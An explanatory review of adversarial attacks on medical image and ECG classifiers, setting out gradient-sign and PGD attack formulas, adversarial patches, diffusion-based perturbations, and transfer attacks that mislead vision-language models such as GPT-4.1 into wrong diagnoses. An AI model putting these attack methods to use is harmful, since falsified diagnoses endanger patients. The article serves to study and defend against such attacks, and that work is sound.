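# Adversarial examples in medical image and ECG classifiers, and the trade-off between robustness and generalisation

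## How a tiny change to a scan or heart tracing can mislead a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, even though its true label stays the same. In medicine, the input may be a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and the label is a diagnosis. An alteration too small for a clinician to notice can change the model's prediction from "diseased" to "healthy", with high confidence in both cases.

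Adversarial examples are a security concern because a hospital or an insurer may act on a model's output, and somebody may gain by changing it. They also matter when nobody is attacking the model. If an invisible change flips the answer, the model may depend on patterns that have little to do with the disease, and it could then also misclassify images from a new scanner. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because training a model to resist attack changes its accuracy in other ways, sometimes for the worse.

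The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea of adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004, with a forerunner in 1988. For neural networks, it starts with two papers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed a similar method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then showed how to compute the attack quickly in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) applied it to retinal, chest and skin images in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*.

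### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier takes numbers as input. The pneumonia detector in *CheXNet* (2017) works on chest X-rays at 224 × 224 pixels, a much lower resolution than the original film. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and networks designed for colour photographs take three even for a greyscale X-ray.

An ECG is a table of voltages. The standard hospital recording lasts 10 seconds and has 12 leads, each showing the heart from a different angle. At 250 or 500 samples per second, the table has 12 × 2,500 or 12 × 5,000 numbers, according to *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram*. Watches and patch monitors record a single lead. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used single-lead recordings lasting between 9 seconds and about a minute.

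A classifier outputs a set of probabilities. The network that Han and colleagues attacked classifies a heart tracing as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm, or noise. The chest X-ray model in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) outputs 14 separate probabilities, for findings such as pneumonia, fracture and fluid around the lungs, because one patient can have several at once.

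Where the answers exclude one another, the network first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write the conversion, called softmax, as

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

When a classifier has only two classes, diseased and healthy, the probability of disease is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the disease score minus the healthy score. The probability is 50% when $s$ is 0, 95% when $s$ is about 2.94, and 5% when $s$ is about −2.94. To move the probability from 95% to 5%, an attacker has to lower $s$ by about six.

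### Training changes the weights, an attack changes the input

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is 0.05 if the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 95%, and 3.0 if it gives only 5%.

A network has many adjustable weights, written together as $\theta$. Training adjusts them to make the loss small on the training cases. Each step computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many times.

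An attack uses the same loss as training and nearly the same calculation. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that training adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The attacker therefore needs the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one number for every pixel value or voltage sample in the input $x$. Standard software for training networks computes it in a single backward pass.

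The lecture notes conclude from this that there was never much reason to expect classifiers to behave well on inputs picked by an opponent, and that seems right. Ordinary training aims for a low average loss on cases like those in the training data and does not account for such inputs.

Now the formal definition. Let $h(x)$ be the class to which the model assigns input $x$, and suppose that it is correct, so $h(x) = y$. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ with

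$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad h(x') \ne y.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry per input number. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of those changes, ignoring sign, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. For images, the budget is commonly given in grey levels. An ordinary image file has levels from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 1/255 lets each pixel value change by at most one level. Size can also be measured in other ways, for example by the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, but Ma and colleagues describe the per-pixel limit as the most common, because it agrees best with what people perceive.

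The definition assumes that $y$ is still the true diagnosis of $x'$, but a limit on the size of the perturbation can't guarantee this. A small $\varepsilon$ is a proxy for a doctor reading both inputs the same way. This proxy works well for a picture of a panda but is less reliable for a borderline scan on which specialists already disagree. For ECGs, the per-sample limit also allows shapes that no heart produces. Han and colleagues found square steps in the tracings that standard attacks made, and smoothed the perturbation to remove them.

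### The gradient-sign attack and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or with 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. The sizes of the gradient entries aren't needed. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, a sum with one term per pixel value. Because the budget limits each value separately, the sum is largest when every value moves as far as it can.

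When each pixel in images of handwritten digits could change by up to a quarter of the full pixel range, this single step made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People still read the digits without trouble after a change of that size, because the digits are practically black ink on white.

One step works well only if the gradient at the starting image is a good guide to the loss everywhere within the budget, and in a deep network it often is not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the rule is

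$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ of them, and $\alpha$ is the step size, smaller than $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection: if a step has carried any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ away from its original, the projection sets it back to the limit. The attack often begins from a random point within the budget instead of from $x$ itself. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

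To test whether a better search could find much more damaging changes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This led the team to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it, and they used digits and small colour photographs, not scans. They are still the main reason why PGD became the standard test, and why withstanding only the one-step attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

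### A worked example

A model simple enough to calculate by hand shows where the leverage comes from. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $s = w \cdot x + b$, in which each of $n$ input numbers has its own weight and $b$ is a constant. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and raises every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. All the terms then pull the same way, and the score falls by

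$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The formula comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. The numbers that follow are illustrative arithmetic and describe no published model.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each has $n$ = 150,528 inputs. If the weights have an average size of $m$ = 0.01 and each input can change by at most one grey level, $\varepsilon$ = 1/255, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model initially gave a 95% probability of disease, this perturbation lowers the score from 2.94 to −2.96 and the probability to about 5%.

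If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by the same amount, most of the terms cancel. The typical change in the score is then $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.015, which moves the 95% to 94.9% or 95.1%. This assumes that every weight has a size of exactly 0.01. If the weights follow a bell curve with the same average size, the typical change is about 0.019. With equal-sized weights, the worst-case change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the typical random change, here 388 times.

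So stability under random noise is poor evidence of stability under attack, and experiments on real networks support this. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise of size $\varepsilon$, it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

If the image is an X-ray whose single grey value fills all three colour channels, 5.9 is an upper limit, because an attacker who alters the X-ray itself must change the three channels together, and their weights may partly cancel. A larger image does not by itself make a model more vulnerable, since $\varepsilon m n$ stays the same if the number of inputs doubles and the weights halve. A deep network is also not a weighted sum, but many are built from linear pieces, so the calculation holds exactly within the piece that contains the image and only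 approximately beyond it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. The MIT lecture notes treat it as one hypothesis, and NIST mentions another, that models use non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

### What the attacker knows, and which error the attacker wants

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model itself. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's architecture and weights. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and says the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst case.

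A black-box attack doesn't require access to the model's internals. The attacker can send the model many slightly different inputs and use the returned probabilities, or even just the diagnoses, to work out how to change the input. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and try the result on the real one. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues described building a surrogate by collecting data similar to the target's training data, labelling them with the target's outputs if available, and training a model on them. An adversarial example is said to transfer when it also misleads a model other than the one it was made on. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer early on, both between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different portions of the data. Many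 real situations fall between knowing all of the internals and knowing none, for instance when the attacker knows which public architecture a developer used but not the final weights.

An untargeted attack aims at any wrong answer, and the formulas above are of this type. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong answer $t$, for example "normal rhythm" for a patient with atrial fibrillation. The one-step version then becomes

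$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big),$$

with a minus sign because the attacker now wants a low loss on the label $t$. Papers on radiology sometimes use another name: *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls such attacks "directional". They are usually harder than untargeted ones. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that an untargeted attack only has to lower the model's confidence in the right answer, whereas a targeted attack has to raise its confidence in a chosen wrong one. When a model has only two possible answers the distinction vanishes, and a good many medical classifiers are of that kind. This makes it risky to compare their attack success rates with those of models that choose among a thousand everyday objects.

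### Adversarial training

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss on one case under the worst perturbation within the budget. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over cases drawn from $D$, the source of the training data. The outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

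The computer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. It repeats the attack for the next batch, because the earlier perturbations were computed for the old weights. This is slow because every update requires several extra gradient calculations.

Adversarial training partly works. The best digit classifier that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 46%. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attack than to classify unaltered images.

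PGD-trained networks also withstood a range of other attacks within the same budget. Han and colleagues' objection that adversarial training guards only against the attack that generated the training examples is therefore too strong if taken literally. But it is correct about changes outside the budget, such as a small rotation or a larger but smoother distortion, which the min-max formula does not cover.

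Evidence is mixed on how adversarial training affects accuracy on unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the first practical version using the one-step attack, saw the error on unaltered digits fall from 0.94% to 0.84%. NIST, drawing on another decade of results, writes that improving robustness usually reduces accuracy on clean data and describes the trade-off as inherent.

### Three kinds of accuracy

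Whether a defence has helped depends on the test cases. Papers on medical models have used "generalisability" to mean either accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data or accuracy on cases from elsewhere. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other, so the two need separate names.

| Quantity | Cases in the test |
|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | Unaltered, unseen cases from the same source as the training data |
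| Accuracy under attack | Adversarial examples made with a stated attack and a stated budget |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy, corruption shift | Cases with an artificial change, such as added noise, blur or altered contrast |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy, site shift | Cases from a new hospital, a new device or a new patient population |

The *CheXNet* test measures standard performance. Its 420 test images come from the same public collection as the training images, but from different patients.

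Accuracy under attack means little unless it is reported with the attack used and its budget, the largest change the attack may make to the input. The figure is always optimistic, because a better attack within the same budget can only lower it. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Medical papers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *CheXNet* reports 0.768 for pneumonia, so the patient with pneumonia gets the higher score in about 77 of 100 such pairs. An attacker who lowers the scores of diseased cases and raises those of healthy ones can drive AUROC well below 0.5, which ordinary noise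 almost never does.

Out-of-distribution accuracy matters because, as Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness*, the data a model receives in use do not follow the distribution of its training data. Corruption shift is easier to study than site shift because the experimenter blurs the test images while the patients and their diagnoses stay the same. Site shift changes the machine, the mix of patients, how common the disease is, and perhaps the doctors' labelling habits, all at once. A model that becomes more accurate on blurred images may therefore not become more accurate at another hospital.

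AUROC may not reflect all of the damage. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a clinic that keeps its old cut-off will miss cases. Only data from the new site can show whether this is happening, and such data are expensive. Han and colleagues call for expert-labelled ECG recordings from multiple environments and from each new version of the recording device.

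## Direct attacks on retinal, chest and skin image classifiers

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested whether medical classifiers have adversarial examples by training and attacking three of them: one for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. All three failed completely under attack. Later teams made the perturbations smaller, used image generators to produce them, and attacked chatbots that can read scans. Not all of the newer results are better evidence, partly because some teams did not report how well the model read the unaltered images.

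### The Harvard and MIT experiment

The retinal photographs came from a public competition that graded diabetic retinopathy by severity. Finlayson and colleagues used the grades to sort the images into those with "referable" disease, meaning grade 2 or worse, and those without. For the chest task, they took X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" or "no finding" from the public ChestX-ray14 collection. They excluded "no finding" images of patients who had been labelled "pneumothorax" at another time. The skin images, of benign and malignant moles, came from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. They set aside 12% of the retinal data and 15% of the other two sets for testing. They split the retinal and chest data by patient, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test images.

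Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. As was usual at the time, the team started with a version trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet photos, then trained it further on the medical images. The skin model's AUROC was 0.858, against 0.91 to 0.94 for the published system it was modelled on, but the comparison is rough because the test data differed.

The invisible attack used 20 steps of PGD and changed each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of the 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The team computed one version on the target model (white-box) and another on a separately trained ResNet-50 (black-box). The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

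| Test images | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch from a natural image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
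| Optimised patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every healthy image received a higher disease score than every diseased one. Under the white-box attack, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%.

The black-box results matter more for security because an outsider rarely has the model's weights. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which helps the attacker, but this is a plausible assumption because nearly all successful medical image classifiers of the time started from one of a few public networks. Perturbations computed on the surrogate made the retinal model misclassify almost every image, but the skin model still classified more than a third of its images correctly.

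Adversarial images can also fail almost entirely to transfer between models. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye-image classifiers, describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues on diabetic retinopathy. Adversarial photographs made on one convolutional network cut the accuracy of another by 45%, but cut the accuracy of a hybrid system, which bases its diagnosis on detected lesions, by only 0.6%. This is encouraging for the hybrid design but weak evidence that it is robust, because the photographs were made to attack a different model.

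### Visible patches

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have that image in digital form. An adversarial patch removes this requirement. It is a conspicuous, sticker-like pattern that the attacker computes once and can then place on any image. Finlayson and colleagues looked for the patch that solves

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p, X, L, T))\big].$$

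The function $A$ rotates and rescales patch $p$ according to $T$, then pastes it onto image $X$ at location $L$. $P$ is the probability that the model then gives to the wrong label $\hat y$. The average is over many images, positions and rotations, so the finished patch does not depend on its exact position.

Patches built with full access to the model reduced accuracy to 0.3% or lower. Patches built on a surrogate model still kept accuracy below 10% on all three tasks, and on skin images they transferred far better than the invisible perturbation had.

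A patch can lower accuracy simply by hiding part of the image. To measure this effect, the team also made control patches from the real images that the model assigned most confidently to the wrong class. These did far less harm than the optimised patches, leaving accuracy at 78.5% for retinal, 92.1% for chest and 67.5% for skin images, so most of the damage came from the optimised pattern.

In the chest control, the classifier still got 92.1% of the images right, but its AUROC dropped to 0.539, barely better than chance. Accuracy can be misleading when healthy images greatly outnumber diseased ones, because a model that nearly always predicts "no finding" will still have high accuracy.

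The team added the patches to the image files with software rather than photographing printed ones. A related attack, called a universal perturbation, adds a single invisibly faint pattern to the whole image and misleads a model on most inputs. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski cite work by Hirano and colleagues on such perturbations in medical imaging.

### One grey level is enough

Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 classifiers on the same three tasks to see how small a perturbation would suffice. They had full access to the model and counted any wrong answer as a success. At 1/255, a change of one grey level, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal and chest images and 0.43% on skin images. The one-step gradient-sign attack left accuracy at 1.2% on retinal images and 1.9% on chest images but 30% on skin images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the skin classifier seem much more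 robust than it was.

They also trained a three-class chest model (no finding, pneumothorax or mass) and a four-class model that added nodule. The table shows these models' accuracy when the budget was less than a third of a grey level.

| Chest model | Unaltered | One-step attack, 0.3/255 | PGD, 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 94.0% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| Three classes | 90.0% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
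| Four classes | 84.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that models with more classes are more vulnerable. The one-step attack results are consistent with this, but the four-class model was also less accurate before the attack and had more wrong classes for the attacker to aim for. Under PGD, the accuracy of all three models is so close to zero that the differences hardly matter.

An attacker also could not easily use a change of 0.3 grey levels. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving the altered X-ray would round most of the perturbation away. The 0.3-level result shows how steeply the model's output changes around a normal image, but the 1/255 result is more relevant as a practical threat.

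The chest baseline is weak. The two-class model had 94% accuracy on unaltered images but a reported AUROC of only 0.61, against 0.937 for Finlayson and colleagues' model on nearly the same task. Part of the gap may come from how AUROC was calculated. Ma and colleagues appear to have computed it from the models' yes/no answers instead of their scores, which would make it the average of the accuracy on healthy cases and the accuracy on diseased cases. The skin results fit this explanation exactly, since 385 of 398 benign and 82 of 135 malignant images correct would give both the reported accuracy of 87.62% and AUROC of 78.74%. If the same holds for the chest model, it detected only about a quarter of the collapsed lungs.

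The chest result alone is therefore poor evidence about how a good clinical model would behave. The retinal classifier was much better, with 91% accuracy and a reported AUROC of 0.82, but it failed just as completely at the same perturbation budget, so a weak baseline can't fully explain the failures.

Ma and colleagues argue that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, mainly because the networks are too large for the task. Their figure for everyday photographs, a perturbation budget above 8/255, comes from targeted attacks, whereas their own attacks were untargeted and therefore easier. This difference alone makes the size of the gap uncertain.

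### Existence is not frequency

An accuracy of 0% under attack means that, for every test image, the attacker found at least one altered version within the perturbation limit that the model misclassified. This figure doesn't measure what share of all possible small changes would cause an error, or how often a clinic would receive such an image.

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a DenseNet121, the type of network behind *CheXNet*, on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal cases. On 150 test images, a one-step attack with a budget of 0.021 cut accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They point out that scanner calibration and JPEG compression change pixel values by similar amounts, and infer that clinical systems "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone". This inference risks conflating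 ordinary pixel changes with changes chosen to mislead the classifier.

A successful attack on a classifier doesn't show that image compression will also cause errors, because an attack chooses the direction of each change to raise the model's error and compression does not. Compression artefacts are not random noise either, though, and they may well do harm. Running the classifier on compressed images would show whether they do.

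The experiment probably also understates what a determined attacker could do. Accuracy was slightly higher at a budget of 0.043 (64.0%) than at 0.021 (62.0%). A larger budget contains every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so a good search could not do worse with it. The single large step probably overshoots, and PGD would be the obvious next test.

More recent networks remain vulnerable. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares four compact networks on MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical image sets that includes skin, chest and retinal images. All four lost accuracy sharply under both the one-step attack and PGD, and the best performer varied by dataset. The design choices that had helped on unaltered images and under realistic corruptions did not protect the networks against white-box attacks, which is one more reason to distinguish corruption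 shift from attacks.

Training makes a much larger difference. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports balanced accuracy on five MedMNIST sets under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, at a budget of 4/255. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a model cannot inflate it by always choosing the most common class. Models that relied on non-robust features scored 0%. Adversarially trained models scored between 57% and 74%, compared with 73% to 84% on the unaltered images. On pneumonia X-rays, for example, the adversarially trained model went from 83.7% to 73.9%. Total failure at this budget therefore results from ordinary training and is not inevitable for medical classifiers.

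### When the success rate needs a baseline

Many papers summarise an attack by its success rate alone. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that this is not enough, because it leaves out how large and how visible the change to the image was. They ran 3,500 combinations of dataset, attack, budget, surrogate and target, using images of tissue slides, skin lesions and retinas, as well as chest X-rays. Four of the seven networks were convolutional networks, which process an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and three were vision transformers, which compare distant parts of the image directly.

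The success rate barely depended on the size of the perturbation. As the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, black-box success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% against the convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% against the transformers. The correlation between success and image similarity was never stronger than 0.17 in either family. Curl and colleagues conclude from this that success rate and perturbation size measure different aspects of an attack and that papers should report both.

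The recommendation is sensible, but the line is probably flat because the networks kept their ImageNet weights and had no further training on medical images. Curl and colleagues counted every image misclassified after the perturbation as a success, and they give no accuracy for unaltered images. A network guessing at random among the nine tissue types in the slide collection would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack, so a larger budget could add little. The budget mattered a great deal in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the classifiers had learned their tasks. The one-step attack left the two-class chest model with 16.3% accuracy at 0.3/255 and 1.9% at 1/255.

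The same doubt applies to the high transfer rates between transformers. A simple fix is to count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

### Chest X-rays from an image generator

All the invisible attacks described so far keep pixel changes within a fixed limit. Natural-looking changes to a radiograph, such as in contrast or lung texture, can exceed that limit at many pixels. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts, to search for changes like these that mislead a classifier.

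Their attack first compresses the X-ray into a shorter list of numbers, $z_0$, and adds random noise $\eta$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta.$$

The factor $a_t$ sets how much of the original survives. The generator then estimates the noise, using both $z_t$ and a prompt, and subtracts its estimate $\hat\eta$ to recover an image:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\hat\eta(z_t, t, e)}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

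Here $e$ is the numerical form of the prompt, "chest X-ray image of [placeholder] pathology", in which the placeholder has no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts the part of the system that turns the prompt into $e$ until the reconstructed X-ray misleads the classifier. The generator and the classifier stay fixed. Among the successful images, the attack keeps the one closest to the original.

Pal and colleagues tested this on three kinds of network, both for a single disease (atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung) and for 15 findings at once. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on unaltered images, then under PGD, then under the diffusion attack.

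| Task | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.79 / 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.66 / 0.40 |
| Multiple findings | 0.83 / 0.56 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.50 / 0.44 |

The diffusion attack was the most effective in every column. Its images were also the closest to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical), compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for the one-step attack.

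However, the comparison with PGD is unconvincing. PGD lowered the ResNet's score on atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, although Finlayson and colleagues had used it to reduce a ResNet's AUROC to zero. The one-step attack covered the X-rays in visible noise but lowered the same ResNet's score only to 0.733. Noise that strong should do far more harm if it follows the gradient, so the conventional attacks were probably badly set up. The classifiers were also mediocre before the attacks.

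The diffusion attack was far from reliable. The AUROC for atelectasis was 0.39 to 0.56 under attack, but it would have been 0 if every image had been pushed across the 50% threshold to the wrong side. Some of the damage may not come from the adjusted prompt, because compressing an X-ray, adding noise and rebuilding it also changes the image. Pal and colleagues compare the attacked images only with untouched originals. Running the same reconstruction with a neutral prompt would show how much the adjusted prompt adds.

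An unlimited change also makes it harder to know whether the diagnosis has stayed the same. Pal and colleagues had a clinician compare the images, and the clinician's reading was unchanged for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of those in the multi-disease task. For the remaining quarter, the classifier may have been right to change its answer, in which case the images are not adversarial examples as defined. The atelectasis result is much clearer and suggests that plausible-looking changes can mislead a classifier without changing a doctor's reading, though one clinician's judgment is limited evidence.

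Simple defences helped little. When EfficientNet classified multiple findings, blurring the attacked images raised its AUROC from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Adding attacked images to the training data raised it to as much as 0.536, still far below the 0.799 it reached on unaltered X-rays.

### Models that read a scan and write an answer

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are general-purpose examples, and other models have had extra training on medical data. An attacker cannot compute gradients through a commercial model that runs on its owner's servers. Current attacks therefore use a public surrogate, usually a version of CLIP, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its description have similar lists.

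Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, start from the observation that different models attend to different parts of an image. Their attack obtains a caption from an image-captioning model, finds the regions that match the caption, and spends most of the budget there. For an image $R$ pixels wide and high, the limit for the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = r\varepsilon + \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum M}\,(1-r)\,\varepsilon R^2,$$

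where $M_{ij}$ measures how relevant the pixel is to the caption and $r$ is the share of the budget spread evenly over the image. So $\varepsilon$ is the average limit here, and relevant pixels can change by more than that. This makes the budget more generous than an equal number in the experiments of Finlayson or Ma and their colleagues.

As a medical case study, Zhang and colleagues used 100 chest X-rays, 25 each of normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. They altered the images using only the surrogate, without querying the target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and then asked GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis. It misdiagnosed 61 of the 100. In one case, it correctly reported lung opacity in the original image but reported COVID-19 in the altered one, with high confidence and a detailed description of matching findings.

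Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 unaltered images GPT-4.1 got wrong, so the 61% is hard to interpret. If it had already misread 40 of them, the attack might account for as few as 21 errors. The omission matters because the task is hard. COVID-19 also shows up as opacities in the lung, and they call the two categories challenging to tell apart. They did report a baseline for everyday photographs, where GPT-4o misclassified 2.2% of the unaltered images.

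Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, put the perturbation in the opposite place. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, leaves the diagnostic region alone and changes only the background. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a false but plausible diagnosis for the image.
2. A segmentation model outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack selects the ten largest square patches outside it.
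3. Over 300 small steps, the attack changes those patches so that four CLIP surrogates represent the image much as they would represent the false diagnosis.
4. An extra term in the loss rewards changes that draw the surrogate's attention from the diagnostic region to the altered background.

Ghosh and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs, and CT and MRI scans, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They compared each model's report on the altured image with its report on the original, using GPT-4 to score how far the diagnosis had moved in a plausible but wrong direction. Higher scores mean a more successful attack. The table also gives the best score among five earlier attacks.

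| Model | Chest X-rays | Best earlier attack | Skin images | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B (general, open) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (general, open) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general, closed) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
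| GPT-5 (general, closed) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

These scores are a language model's ratings, so they are more useful for comparing models and attacks than as error rates. GPT-5's 0.46 does not mean that it misdiagnosed 46% of the patients. Medical training gave no consistent protection, since the two medical models had the highest and the lowest scores in the table on chest X-rays. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason step by step, such as MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are harder to mislead. This may be true, but the models also differ in size, training data and image encoder, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of reasoning training.

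The reports could change drastically. In one example, the report on a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan. In another, a possible mole became a suspected malignant melanoma.

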